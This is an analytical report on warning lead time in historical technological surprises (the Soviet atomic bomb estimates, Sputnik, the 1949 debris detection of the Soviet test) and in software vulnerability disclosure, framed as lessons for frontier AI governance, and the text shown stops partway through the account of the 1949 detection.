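# How states responded to sudden revelations of dangerous technical capability, and what this means for frontier AI

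## What lead time is and how to measure it

Governments sometimes learn, with little or no preparation, that someone can now do something dangerous that officials had thought impossible, years away, or beyond that particular rival. In this report, a *revelation* is the event by which a government or the public finds out. Officials discussing the problem repeatedly cite four revelations. In August 1949, the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, years before American intelligence thought it likely. In October 1957, it put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. In 2010, private security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. In April 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that let strangers read fragments of a server's memory, including passwords.

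The question in all four cases is what gave a government time when someone with authority could still act and make a difference. The same question applies to frontier AI models, the most capable in existence at a given moment, because a company can know what its model can do before any government does.

### Surprised at what, and who is surprised

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, define a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, changes a strategic domain and therefore demands a major response. They concede that because the response is part of the definition, policymakers partly decide whether a surprise was strategic.

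The surprise can be the capability itself, its timing, or its use. In 1982, biologists were surprised by a capability itself when they learned that prions, which contain no DNA or RNA, can carry infection. Langan Riekhof and Lin's example of surprising timing is the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949, which Washington had expected later. The use was the surprise when soldiers in Ukraine began dropping grenades from small camera drones, which hobbyists were already known to fly. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, made nearly the same distinctions in *Capability Surprise* (2009), between new technology, known technology that a rival fields faster than expected, and existing equipment in a new role.

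The distinction matters when measuring lead time. A government surprised only by timing probably has a plan it can carry out early. If the capability itself is the surprise, officials also need time to believe it is real before they act. If the surprise is a new use, the technology may have been on sale for years, so the date it first existed is almost useless for measuring how long anyone had to prepare.

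Langan Riekhof and Lin count a development as a surprise only if it surprises a decision maker responsible for policy on it. Such a person can be surprised even after a warning, because the warning came too early, described something that seemed improbable, or did not fit the agenda. Their recent example is R1, the AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It shocked the US policy community but not most AI researchers, who had already been reading the Chinese papers. The Defense Science Board similarly concluded that someone had foreseen nearly every older event it considered, and that the failure lay in deciding which of many forecasts to act on.

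An office can also know for weeks while the public knows nothing, and the government still faces a startled public when the news breaks. The secrecy that protected the information also kept everyone outside the office from preparing. "The government knew" is therefore too coarse to be of much use. Measuring lead time requires knowing which office knew, since when, and whether it could do anything.

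### Five dates

The method is to record the same five dates for every case.

| Date | What counts | Usual difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | First successful test, launch or working attack | Whoever has it often keeps it secret |
| A responsible office learns of it | First day an office with a duty to act has the information | Early hints look clearer in hindsight |
| Confirmation | The office, or experts it trusts, accept the evidence | Confidence tends to grow in stages |
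| The public learns | First public account | Leaks can come before the official announcement |
| A defence is in place | Protection covers most of what was at risk | Against some capabilities no full defence exists |

*Lead time* runs from the day a responsible office learns of the capability to a later event, and one always has to say which event. *Usable lead time* is what remains after the delays:

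usable lead time = lead time − (days spent confirming + days spent passing the finding on + days spent deciding)

The calculation assumes that someone has the authority and the means to act. If nobody does, usable lead time is zero, however much time remains.

Military intelligence analysts have long made the same point about warning. Proctor (2024) makes it a principle that warning must leave decision makers enough time to decide and to carry out the decision. Grabo writes in *Strategic Warning* that ten minutes or even three hours does not give political leaders much time to reach new decisions and implement them. Her best example is the Netherlands in 1940. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, told the Dutch attaché in Berlin of nearly every date Hitler set for the attack in the west, and of the postponements, reportedly 29 in all. Oster gave a week's notice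 of the real date, 10 May. The Dutch did not even alert their forces, while the Belgians, who also had repeated warnings, put theirs on general alert. None of the seven days of Dutch lead time was usable. The Dutch lost it all at the point of confirmation, because after so many false alarms they no longer believed the source.

Officials can partly choose how long to spend confirming a warning. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that the idea of an unambiguous warning gives policymakers a false sense of security. In the subtraction above, confirming, passing on and deciding happen one after another, but they can overlap. An office that starts cheap precautions while its experts are still checking recovers some of that time.

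### The vocabulary of software flaws

Two of the four historical cases, and most of the recent ones, concern software, which has its own terms. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's maker (the *vendor*) never intended. An *exploit* is a working method of taking advantage of that flaw, and a *patch* is the vendor's fix. A *zero-day* is a flaw for which the vendor has no fix when someone first uses or finds it. The name refers to the number of days the vendor has had to prepare.

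Someone who finds a flaw can publish it at once, which leaves the vendor at most a day, according to *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The usual alternative is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and the public hears later, on an agreed date. The period of secrecy in between is called the *embargo*. A *CERT*, or computer emergency response team, often acts as an intermediary, taking in reports of flaws and attacks and coordinating the response. CyberScoop credits CERT/CC with pioneering this model.

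Embargoes are fragile. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes an embargo as a courtesy to the vendor that can be extended, and says its chance of failure "grows dramatically" as more parties join. It calls an embargo "effectively moot" once attackers are using the flaw or word has leaked. A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) points out that researchers and criminals study new patches, including unannounced ones, to work out what they repair.

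This makes it unclear when the public learns. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which examines Java software packages, finds that an openly described fix usually makes a flaw public before its entry appears in the US National Vulnerability Database. For 106 flaws, the repaired version came out only after that entry, and projects that depended on the faulty package waited weeks to months for it. The sensible rule is to use the earliest day an attentive outsider could have known, and to note the official date beside it.

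The nearest thing to a precedent for the five dates also comes from CERT/CC. Its *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* follows six events: the vendor knows, a fix is ready, users have installed it, the public knows, an exploit is public, and attacks occur. Six events could occur in 720 orders, but causal constraints, such as that a vendor cannot fix a flaw it doesn't know about, leave 70. According to CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories*, the best is the order above, and the worst begins with attacks. CERT/CC calculates that if chance alone determined each next event, users would have the fix installed before the public knew in fewer than one history in 25, so achieving this takes skill or a good deal of luck. But the model leaves out two things an official would need when deciding whether to take a tax system offline, which are the time between events, a gap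 CERT/CC acknowledges, and the role of a government office.

### Thirty days, and where they go

In a hypothetical case, a researcher reports a serious flaw to a national cybersecurity office on day 0 and announces that she will publish it on day 30. Lead time against disclosure is 30 days.

The office spends 5 days reproducing the flaw. Passing the finding to the vendor and to the ministries that run the affected systems takes another 3. Those ministries then need 7 days to decide on emergency maintenance, because it means shutting down services people use. These delays total 15 days and leave 15 usable days. If the vendor has a tested patch ready by day 15 and installing it everywhere takes 12 days, the defence is in place on day 27, three days before publication.

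Twelve days would be quick for a full fix. CyberScoop quotes officials at CISA, the agency that protects US civilian government networks, as saying in June 2026 that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. The officials took these figures from an annual report by the telecoms company Verizon. If installation takes 43 days in the example, the defence arrives on day 58, four weeks after publication. Even an office that confirmed, passed on and decided everything on day 0, with a patch already waiting, would finish 13 days late, so faster decisions could not close the gap. That would take faster installation, a longer embargo, or a stopgap that blocks the attack without the patch.

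CISA has chosen to speed up the installation of patches. Its 10 June directive (CISA, 2026) tells federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. Agencies have three days to fix the most urgent flaws, and The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* links the change to the threat from AI. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day limit, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. The deadline assumes that a patch or other mitigation already exists, as the legal commentary *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* notes, so it does not shorten the wait for one.

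So far, lead time has ended at publication. Now suppose attackers find the same flaw independently and start using it on day 10. Lead time to first hostile use is 10 days and the delays still total 15, so usable lead time is minus 5 days. The systems are open to attack from day 10 to day 27, even though the office beat its publication deadline.

The two clocks differ because defenders choose the day of publication and can sometimes move it, while attackers choose the day of first use, which defenders may never learn. First use can come before the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports an estimate by Google's security researchers that exploitation in 2025 began, on average, seven days before the patch came out. In 2018 the average was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few very long intervals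 can shift such averages a lot. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites an earlier study of how soon exploit code appears in public, which found a median of 2 days and a mean of 91.

A government that misses the first attack can still prevent most of the damage if its defences are in place before the flaw is disclosed. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also cite work by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş on 18 flaws that attackers used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. Only a small number of attackers had the flaws early. Many more used them after disclosure, and the volume of attacks rose by up to about 100,000 times.

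### What the record leaves out

Four historical cases are a small sample, and they are famous because they went badly or caused alarm. They are also mostly American, or at least Americans wrote most of the literature on them. The Defense Science Board's list has the same bias, since all 18 entries, from Pearl Harbor to a Chinese anti-satellite weapon, were surprises to the United States. A definition that requires a major response biases the selection further by excluding events after which governments did little.

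The most obvious omissions are quiet successes. If an office hears of a flaw and gets it fixed before anyone outside notices, there is no revelation and usually no written history. One entry on the Board's list comes close. The Board records that the United States was prepared for much quieter Soviet submarines because it had anticipated the capability in general. There must be other successes that nobody wrote up. Secret failures are missing too, where a rival used a capability undetected or a government detected it and kept it classified. The missing successes make warning arrangements look worse than they are, while the missing failures make them look better, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

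Hindsight also makes missed warnings look more damning than they are. Someone foresaw nearly every surprise, but governments receive a great many forecasts. A search after the event finds the one that came true and misses the hundreds that looked just as good at the time but came to nothing.

The dates are less reliable than they look, even in software, where people publish hundreds of thousands of records. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gathered 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. None had a public date for when the vendor first heard of it, and only 15.7% had a dated patch. Most of the exploitation dates were the day a catalogue listed the flaw, so the attacks had begun earlier, sometimes by years. In their first measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published exploit code, because one data feed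 did not separate the two.

Two working rules follow for cases whose records are thinner or still classified. An unknown date stays "unknown" rather than being replaced with a plausible guess. The first document showing that an office knew gives the latest date on which it could have learned, so a lead time counted from that document may understate how long the office had to act.

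## Estimating when a rival will succeed: the Soviet bomb and Sputnik

Governments usually have a forecast of a rival's first test or launch long before it happens. Officials use it to decide how much to spend on detection and when their plans must be ready, so a forecast that predicts the event years too late leaves them less time to prepare. In the late 1940s, American analysts badly misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb. In the 1950s they correctly forecast the first Soviet satellite, but this helped the government less than one might expect.

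### How far off the bomb forecasts were

The bomb forecasts came from the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), part of the CIA and of its short-lived predecessor, which combined what all the agencies knew into one judgement. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) quotes most of them. One, the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (CIA, 1948), went to President Truman on 6 July that year. In it, the agency's director, Rear Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. He admitted that he could not determine how far the project had got and was extrapolating from American, British and Canadian experience.

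The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. The gaps below are measured from that day. "Mid" means 1 July and a year alone means 1 January, except that the 1946 range runs to the end of 1953.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date | Gap | Probable date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | 4 months | Any time up to 1953 | Up to 4 years 4 months |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | 4 months | None | n/a |
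| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | 1 year 4 months | None, but "doubtful" before 1953 | 3 years 4 months |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | 10 months | Mid-1953 | 3 years 10 months |
| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950 | 10 months | Mid-1953 | 3 years 10 months |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | 10 months | Mid-1953 | 3 years 10 months |

None of these estimates allowed for a test in 1949, so even an official who planned for the worst case would have been late. According to Steury, the projections became less accurate as they became more precise. The first estimate, which ORE made with almost no evidence, was closer to the actual date than most of those that followed.

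Later accounts differ on how far off the estimates were. History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019) puts the error at one to four years, which is nearly right for the estimates of 1948 and 1949. Others put it at five years or more, which fits none of the formal estimates. The only 1955 date is on a briefing chart that Northrup and Rock describe in their account of how the United States detected the test. The chart listed 1951 as the earliest date, 1953 as the most likely and 1955 as a possibility. The briefing took place four days after the explosion, before anyone in Washington knew about it.

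ORE gave the mid-1953 date again on 20 September, according to Burr (2009). By then Air Force planes had collected radioactive debris from the test, which Truman announced three days later.

Giving two dates also let each side choose one afterwards. Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October that the error was only "a few months" and that he did not think the agency had been surprised. He was presumably counting from mid-1950, but even that date was off by ten months, which is more than "a few". The chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, read out the mid-1953 date instead, and Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". The estimate attached no numbers to "remotely possible" or "most probable", and a range with stated odds would have been harder to argue over.

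### Why the analysts expected a delay

Lowenhaupt, one of the scientists who came to the CIA from the intelligence section of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, describes the forecasting in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. The engineers who ran that section usually worked out the least time a job could take, then judged how much longer it would really take.

They based their earliest date for a Soviet bomb on the American timetable. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one Enrico Fermi had started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The first American bomb exploded 31 months and two weeks after Fermi's reactor started. Adding that interval to 1 June 1947 gives mid-January 1950, which matches the "absolute lower limit" of January 1950 in their report.

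The estimate had the pace about right but started from the wrong date. Lowenhaupt learned years later that the first Soviet reactor had been running since Christmas Day 1946. Applied from that date, the American timetable predicts a test on 8 August 1949, three weeks before the actual one. Some of that match must be luck, because the two projects differed in so many ways. Still, Steury seems too harsh when he writes that American experience offered no valid timeline, since it was a good guide to the minimum time the Soviets would need.

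The bigger error was the three-year slippage from mid-1950 to mid-1953, and uranium was the main reason for it. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore containing at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2%. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little even of this low-grade ore, and Western export controls were meant to keep them short of equipment. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals for which Western analysts had no direct evidence.

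Calcium production provided another kind of evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviets. Very pure calcium can turn uranium compounds into the metal that reactors need. Further reports put the Soviet requirement at 30 tons a month, while American firms made three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses. Shipping papers then showed three railcars of calcium leaving in July 1947 for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where the German chemist Nikolaus Riehl was producing uranium. At that rate the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

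The analysts noticed the contradiction and trusted the ore estimate over the calcium evidence. In June 1947 they reported that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, that the known ore could not supply them, and that the programme was therefore probably going badly. By mid-1949 the calcium stockpile was enough for about 1,500 tons of uranium metal. The ore estimate gave 850 tons as the probable amount and 1,320 as the possible amount, and the analysts still based their forecast on it.

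Lowenhaupt calls this hubris. A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure" and blamed geological reasoning from prewar data. Steury offers a kinder explanation, that most of the analysts were scientists who trusted hard data and were not used to reports from secret sources. Trusting geological measurements over a factory informant who might be lying looked sensible at the time, but this informant's reports agreed with the shipping papers, and laboratory tests on samples of the calcium confirmed that it was pure enough for reactors.

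The case shows the weakness of forecasting from inputs. Forecasters can conclude that a shortage will limit a rival only if they know about all of the rival's supply. Visible work is harder to interpret, but a government that orders 30 tons of purified calcium a month probably expects to have uranium to use it on.

Signs of progress can mislead too. A plutonium reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that the chain reaction continues, and the usual choices were heavy water and very pure graphite. A State Department note on the July 1949 estimate reported "definite proof" of a large Soviet heavy-water programme but not even low-grade rumours of suitable graphite. It added that the Soviets could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if they relied on heavy water alone. They were using graphite, and the CIA still did not know this in 1951, according to the Wilson Center's *The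 CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Nobody had inferred the use of graphite from the purity of the Bitterfeld calcium, although Lowenhaupt points out that it was pure enough for a graphite reactor and that a heavy-water reactor would have tolerated far more impurities.

The analysts also knew about the German scientists. They had traced Riehl's team through letters home and questioned other Germans who came back from job interviews in the Soviet Union. They decided that the lack of rich ore cancelled out any help from the Germans or from Soviet spies in the American project. ORE even held until at least 1950 that the spying had brought the Soviets no benefit. Burr estimates that the spying saved them a year or two.

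Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the Air Force, later went through Soviet physics journals in the Library of Congress. Time reported their finding that Soviet nuclear physics in 1940 was as advanced as any other country's, and that the Soviet Academy of Sciences had set up a uranium committee in April of that year. They concluded that people should have been surprised by how long the Soviet bomb took. Ruggles and Kramish had the benefit of hindsight, but the journals had been available all along.

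### What Washington knew before Sputnik

The Soviet satellite was easier to forecast, partly because Soviet officials kept talking about it. In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme from July 1957 to December 1958. The Soviet Union soon announced that it would do the same.

In September 1954 Richard Bissell, an assistant to the CIA director, wrote that a small satellite was almost certainly feasible within three years and that the United States and the Soviet Union were about equally capable of launching one. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik three years and ten days after his memorandum.

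In December 1955 the US intelligence agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. Within weeks the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence brought the date forward to late 1956 or early 1957, assuming the Soviets spared no expense. In a second National Intelligence Estimate, in March 1957, the agencies judged that the Soviets could launch a satellite that year and would probably make a major effort to be first. In May the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told President Eisenhower about spy-plane evidence of activity at a second Soviet missile site, which some analysts connected with a satellite launch.

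The Soviet statements were less helpful about the date. In April 1956 the CIA reported that Leonid Sedov, whom it took to be the programme's lead scientist, had said the satellites might not be ready in time. Analysts could not tell whether he was admitting to difficulties or trying to slow the Americans down. In July 1957 a Soviet scientist told a colleague that the launch would come in September or October, but this remark stands out only because it proved correct. On 30 September, four days before the satellite reached orbit, the CIA circulated another Soviet scientist's remark that it was still undergoing tests.

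### The choice not to race

Eisenhower's advisers told him that it mattered who launched the first satellite. The National Security Council's *U.S. Scientific Satellite Program* (1955), a policy paper he approved that May, warned that the first nation to launch would gain "considerable prestige and psychological benefits". Nelson Rockefeller, one of his special assistants, called it a race that the country must not lose.

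Eisenhower cared more about the missile programme than about launching a satellite first. In the autumn of 1955 his administration chose the Navy's Vanguard project over an Army proposal to use its existing Redstone rocket. Vanguard would carry better instruments, but parts of its rocket were still in development and it could not fly before 1958, a year later than the Army's proposed satellite. Keeping the satellite separate from the missile programme protected military secrets and stopped it from slowing the missiles. When costs rose in 1956, he told the Council that he had never been notably enthusiastic about the satellite but could not back out.

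He also had a legal interest. No rule settled whether a satellite could pass over a foreign country without permission, and the United States eventually wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. A peaceful scientific satellite would set a precedent for free passage. The historian Walter McDougall argued in 1985, from declassified Council papers, that this was a hidden purpose of the 1955 decision. Historians still disagree about how much it mattered. If it mattered a lot, coming second was less of a loss than it looked, because a Soviet satellite crossing American territory would set the same precedent.

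Eisenhower had the authority and probably the means to launch a satellite first, but chose not to. The March 1957 estimate came 206 days before Sputnik, which left him time to change that decision. The Army put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit 119 days after Sputnik. Its rocket may have been less ready in March than in October, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the lead time was usable. A warning in 1955 or 1956 would have left even more time.

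### Was Sputnik an intelligence success?

On the web page for its release of Sputnik documents, the CIA says the launch stunned the public and the press "but not the US policy and intelligence communities". It says its science office warned Eisenhower as early as 1955 and reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. Andrew Goodpaster, who had been Eisenhower's staff secretary, supported part of this account in 2000, when he recalled the president saying he had been worrying about a Soviet satellite for three years or more.

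The June warning looks weaker in the documents of the time. On 27 June a CIA weekly summary carried a headline about Soviet preparations for an "early launching", but the summary was hedged and noted that official Soviet announcements had revealed nothing new. On 5 July Dulles wrote to the deputy secretary of defense that information on the timing was "very sketchy", and that his science office did not think the evidence was good enough to state any probability. This suggests that the office did not believe a launch was imminent.

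CIA reviewers wrote in 1958 that the agency had been right that the Soviets could orbit a satellite in 1957, but had never predicted that they would. Herbert Scoville, who helped run the science office at the time, told trainees in 1961 that "we guessed right, but still did not succeed", because the office had too few facts to persuade anyone to act.

Eloise Page, who worked in intelligence collection, remembered it differently. Years later she said that her unit had everything by May 1957, including a launch window from 20 September to 4 October, and that the head of the responsible committee, Colonel Jack White, refused to circulate it because he believed nothing the Soviets said. The earliest surviving report with such a window dates from July, so she may have dated it two months too early. If she was right about the rest, Scoville's own agency already had the facts he missed.

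The claim that US intelligence predicted Sputnik therefore holds for the year but not for the date. A more accurate date probably would not have changed anything, since Eisenhower had already decided that being second did not matter much. That decision was his, so it is unfair to count it as an intelligence failure, but it is also hard to give the warning much credit when he did so little with it.

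### Who the estimates reached

The bomb estimates went to the president, the military, the State Department and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, who needed different things from them. According to the State Department note, military planners especially wanted to be safe, so the estimates assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. Northrup and Rock recount that the Air Force's director of intelligence had still objected to the December 1947 estimate, because he thought so optimistic a finding would lull its readers into a false sense of security. A single "most probable" date is more useful to a budget office than to a commander, who needs to know the earliest date he cannot rule out.

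The problem with Sputnik was that few people had heard the warning. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said that the CIA had kept senior members of Congress fully informed. Representative William Minshall, who was almost certainly not among them, accused the agency of being asleep at the switch. In January 1958 CIA staff checked the files and found that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had received five briefings on Soviet missiles in 1956 and 1957, and the Senate Armed Services Committee three. They found no record that anyone had mentioned the satellite estimate before the launch.

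## Detecting and confirming the first Soviet nuclear test, 1949

Analysts predicted that the first Soviet bomb would come in 1953. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a former banker on the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), asked how the United States would know when the Soviets had one. Nobody was watching for it. Strauss proposed *monitoring*, the continuous collection of signs that a capability exists, without the help of whoever has it. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, he wrote that measuring radioactivity in the upper atmosphere was perhaps the only way to discover a foreign test.

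Northrup and Rock record that General Hoyt Vandenberg, then head of central intelligence, raised long-range detection before Strauss did, in September 1946, with General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. Groves replied only at the end of December, saying it was practicable but needed better instruments and procedures. Strauss added impatience and an understanding of how Washington worked. When Hillenkoetter estimated in June 1947 that a workable system would take two years, the AEC's chairman called this unacceptable, and Strauss went to the Navy secretary, James Forrestal. Forrestal was sure that someone was already monitoring, but learned from a few phone calls that nobody was. Strauss then pointed out that if the armed services refused the job, the AEC would have to ask Congress for planes and pilots, and Congress would find out that there was no monitoring.

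On 16 September 1947 General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. His order came with no money and no priority. Two days later the Army Air Forces became the separate US Air Force.

Hillenkoetter's estimate of two years was about right. Regular flights out of Alaska began in April 1949, less than five months before the Soviet test. If the government had waited until its own forecasts made monitoring look urgent, the planes would not have been flying at the time of the test.

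### Doubts, and a trial during American tests

A distant explosion might be detectable by its sound, by the shaking of the ground, or by its radioactive debris. Many of the best-qualified people doubted that any of these methods would work. In December 1947 an advisory panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, expressed "grave doubts" that suitable techniques existed or could be developed. Oppenheimer thought that a bomb exploding high in the air would leave particles too few and too small to collect. Participants at an Air Force meeting in March 1948 saw promise only in seismic detection, and only for explosions at ground level.

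One man at that meeting, Frederick Henriques, was chief scientist of Tracerlab, a two-year-old Boston company that made radiation instruments. Tracerlab had heard of the secret programme only because one of its engineers, while repairing equipment at an Army laboratory, learned of a large planned purchase. Henriques spent most of the night on calculations in his hotel room and concluded that the vaporised bomb would condense into particles big enough to collect.

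In April and May 1948 the United States exploded three bombs at Eniwetok, in the Pacific, in a series called Sandstone. The U.S. Air Force used the series to test ways of detecting nuclear explosions from a distance, in a trial described in its *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948). The organisers had six weeks to prepare and gave their instrument operators a two-week course. Sound instruments detected the explosions no farther than 1,000 to 1,700 miles away. Filters carried by aircraft did much better, collecting debris thousands of miles away.

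The filters also settled the argument about particles, because they left small, separate spots when laid on photographic film. Scientists had expected them to darken the film evenly, since they assumed the radioactive material would stay gaseous and then stick to ordinary dust. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol IV*, Tracerlab's staff isolated 300 of the particles that made the spots, most of them spheres between 2 and 45 thousandths of a millimetre across.

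### How debris reveals and dates an explosion

When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it leaves two lighter nuclei, called fission products. A bomb produces dozens of kinds, or isotopes, most of them radioactive. The *half-life* of a radioactive isotope, the time in which half of its atoms decay, is 2.75 days for molybdenum-99, 12.75 days for barium-140 and 285 days for cerium-144. As the fireball cools, these isotopes condense with the remains of the bomb into particles, and the wind carries the finest ones away. High-altitude winds would take debris from Soviet territory east across the North Pacific, where Air Force weather planes already flew.

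In the 1948 trial, a B-29 in flight forced about 30,000 cubic feet of air an hour through a sheet of paper slightly larger than a newspaper page folded in half. A Geiger counter then measured the paper's radioactivity in counts per minute. A high count did not prove that anyone had exploded a bomb, because the ground gives off radioactive gases, radon and thoron, whose decay products also collect on filters. But they fade quickly, with half-lives between half an hour and 15 hours. A mixture of fission products fades more slowly, roughly according to the rule

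activity = k / t^1.2

where t is the time since the explosion and k is a constant.

Suppose a filter reads 85 counts a minute five days after an explosion. A day later, fission products would give 85 × (5/6)^1.2, or about 68. If the 85 counts came from thoron's decay products, with a half-life of 10 to 15 hours, only 16 to 28 would remain. Repeated counting over a weekend can therefore distinguish fission products from thoron's. It is a poor way to date the explosion, though, because the exponent is not always 1.2. In the 1948 trial, the measured exponent was 1.0.

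For the date, chemists dissolve the filter, separate the elements and compare a short-lived isotope with a longer-lived one. Fresh debris contains the two in a known ratio, R₀, which American laboratories could establish from their own tests and from samples irradiated for the purpose. For the activities of molybdenum-99 and barium-140, the ratio after t days is

R = R₀ × 2^(−t × (1/2.75 − 1/12.75)) ≈ R₀ × 2^(−t/3.5)

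so it halves every three and a half days. If a laboratory finds on 12 September that the ratio has fallen to a sixteenth of its starting value, it has halved four times. That takes 14 days, which puts the explosion on 29 August. (These are invented readings, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.) A measurement 20% off would move the date by less than a day.

The accuracy of the estimated date depends heavily on the choice of isotopes. The ratio of cerium-141 to cerium-144 halves only about every 37 days, so the same 20% error would move the date by nearly ten days.

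For each sample, Tracerlab's chemists worked out when several isotopes had formed, and they called these dates "radioactive birthdays." Matching dates indicated a bomb, which forms all the isotopes at the same moment, rather than a reactor, which produces them over weeks or months.

### The Navy's rainwater

The Naval Research Laboratory in Washington found another way to collect debris, from rainwater. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, recall that a radiation detector on one of the laboratory's roofs gave higher readings when it rained, because rain washes radioactive particles out of the air. To concentrate the particles, the laboratory's chemists borrowed a method from the city's waterworks, in which aluminium sulphate stirred into water forms a fluffy solid that sinks and takes suspended particles with it.

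In June 1948, Navy researchers tested their method for collecting bomb debris from rainwater. They reduced 2,500 gallons of old rainwater from cisterns in the Virgin Islands to five gallons, which contained debris from the American Sandstone tests with the isotopes in the expected proportions. The Navy classified the report Top Secret, and Lockhart and Blifford, who wrote it, at first lacked the clearance to read it.

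A month later a chemist sampled ponds on Shemya, in the Aleutian Islands, and on Kodiak, off Alaska. He found no fission products, which showed that the Soviets had not exploded a bomb in the air in the previous several years. Aircraft filters could not have shown this, since they catch only what is in the air on the day. The finding mattered because anyone who starts monitoring late has to wonder whether the rival has already succeeded.

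By April 1949 the Navy had clean aluminium roofs of 1,000 square feet in Washington and on Kodiak, with gutters and tanks to collect the rainwater. It asked for $80,000 to build a network. According to Navy scientists, the Air Force wanted $32 million for its flights and complained that the Navy's method depended on rain falling in the right place.

### An interim network and its budget

The Air Force unit in charge became known in 1948 as AFOAT-1, short for Air Force Office of Atomic Energy-1. It had few people of its own. The Air Weather Service flew the planes, Tracerlab did most of the chemistry, the Army listened for sound waves, and the Coast and Geodetic Survey watched its seismographs. About 1,300 Air Weather Service personnel supported the network. From April 1949, one squadron flew two missions a day out of Fairbanks, Alaska, one to the North Pole and back and the other to Japan.

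AFOAT-1 constantly struggled for money. It proposed spending $30 million on research and development in the fiscal year that began in July 1948. The Defense Department's Research and Development Board, which controlled such spending, cut this to $12 million and then to $6 million. The board's atomic energy committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, would pay only for work on debris and for studies of how to tell an explosion from an earthquake. A few months earlier, Oppenheimer had called the chance of collecting debris from a thousand miles away "very remote". The Sandstone results had evidently changed his mind, but he still saw little promise in listening for sound.

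The debris the network collected in 1949 could show that a bomb had exploded, roughly when, and something about its design. Analysts could work out where it had exploded only by tracing the winds backwards.

### Alert 112

The Soviet bomb exploded at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, at seven in the morning on 29 August. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska exposed a filter for three hours at 18,000 feet. The crew did not know what the filters were for, only that they had to depressurise the aircraft every three hours to change them. The filter measured 85 counts a minute, above the alarm threshold of 50, and a second filter from the same plane measured 153.

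The message reached Washington shortly after dinner that evening. It was the system's 112th alert. Staff had treated each of the first 111 as a possible Soviet test and traced each to volcanoes, earthquakes or ordinary changes in background radiation. Contaminated equipment had also caused confusion. One B-29 kept returning with radioactive filters until someone realised that it had picked up the radioactivity at Eniwetok.

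This time the count fell slowly. Over the Labor Day weekend, the staff in Washington plotted the readings from Alaska as they arrived, and each one made fresh fission products look more likely. They hesitated to say that a bomb had exploded because their briefing chart listed 1951 as the earliest date. They also did not know whether the plane had met the front or the tail of a radioactive cloud, so they sent up more planes. By Monday, two days after the first reading, one filter showed 20 times the alarm level.

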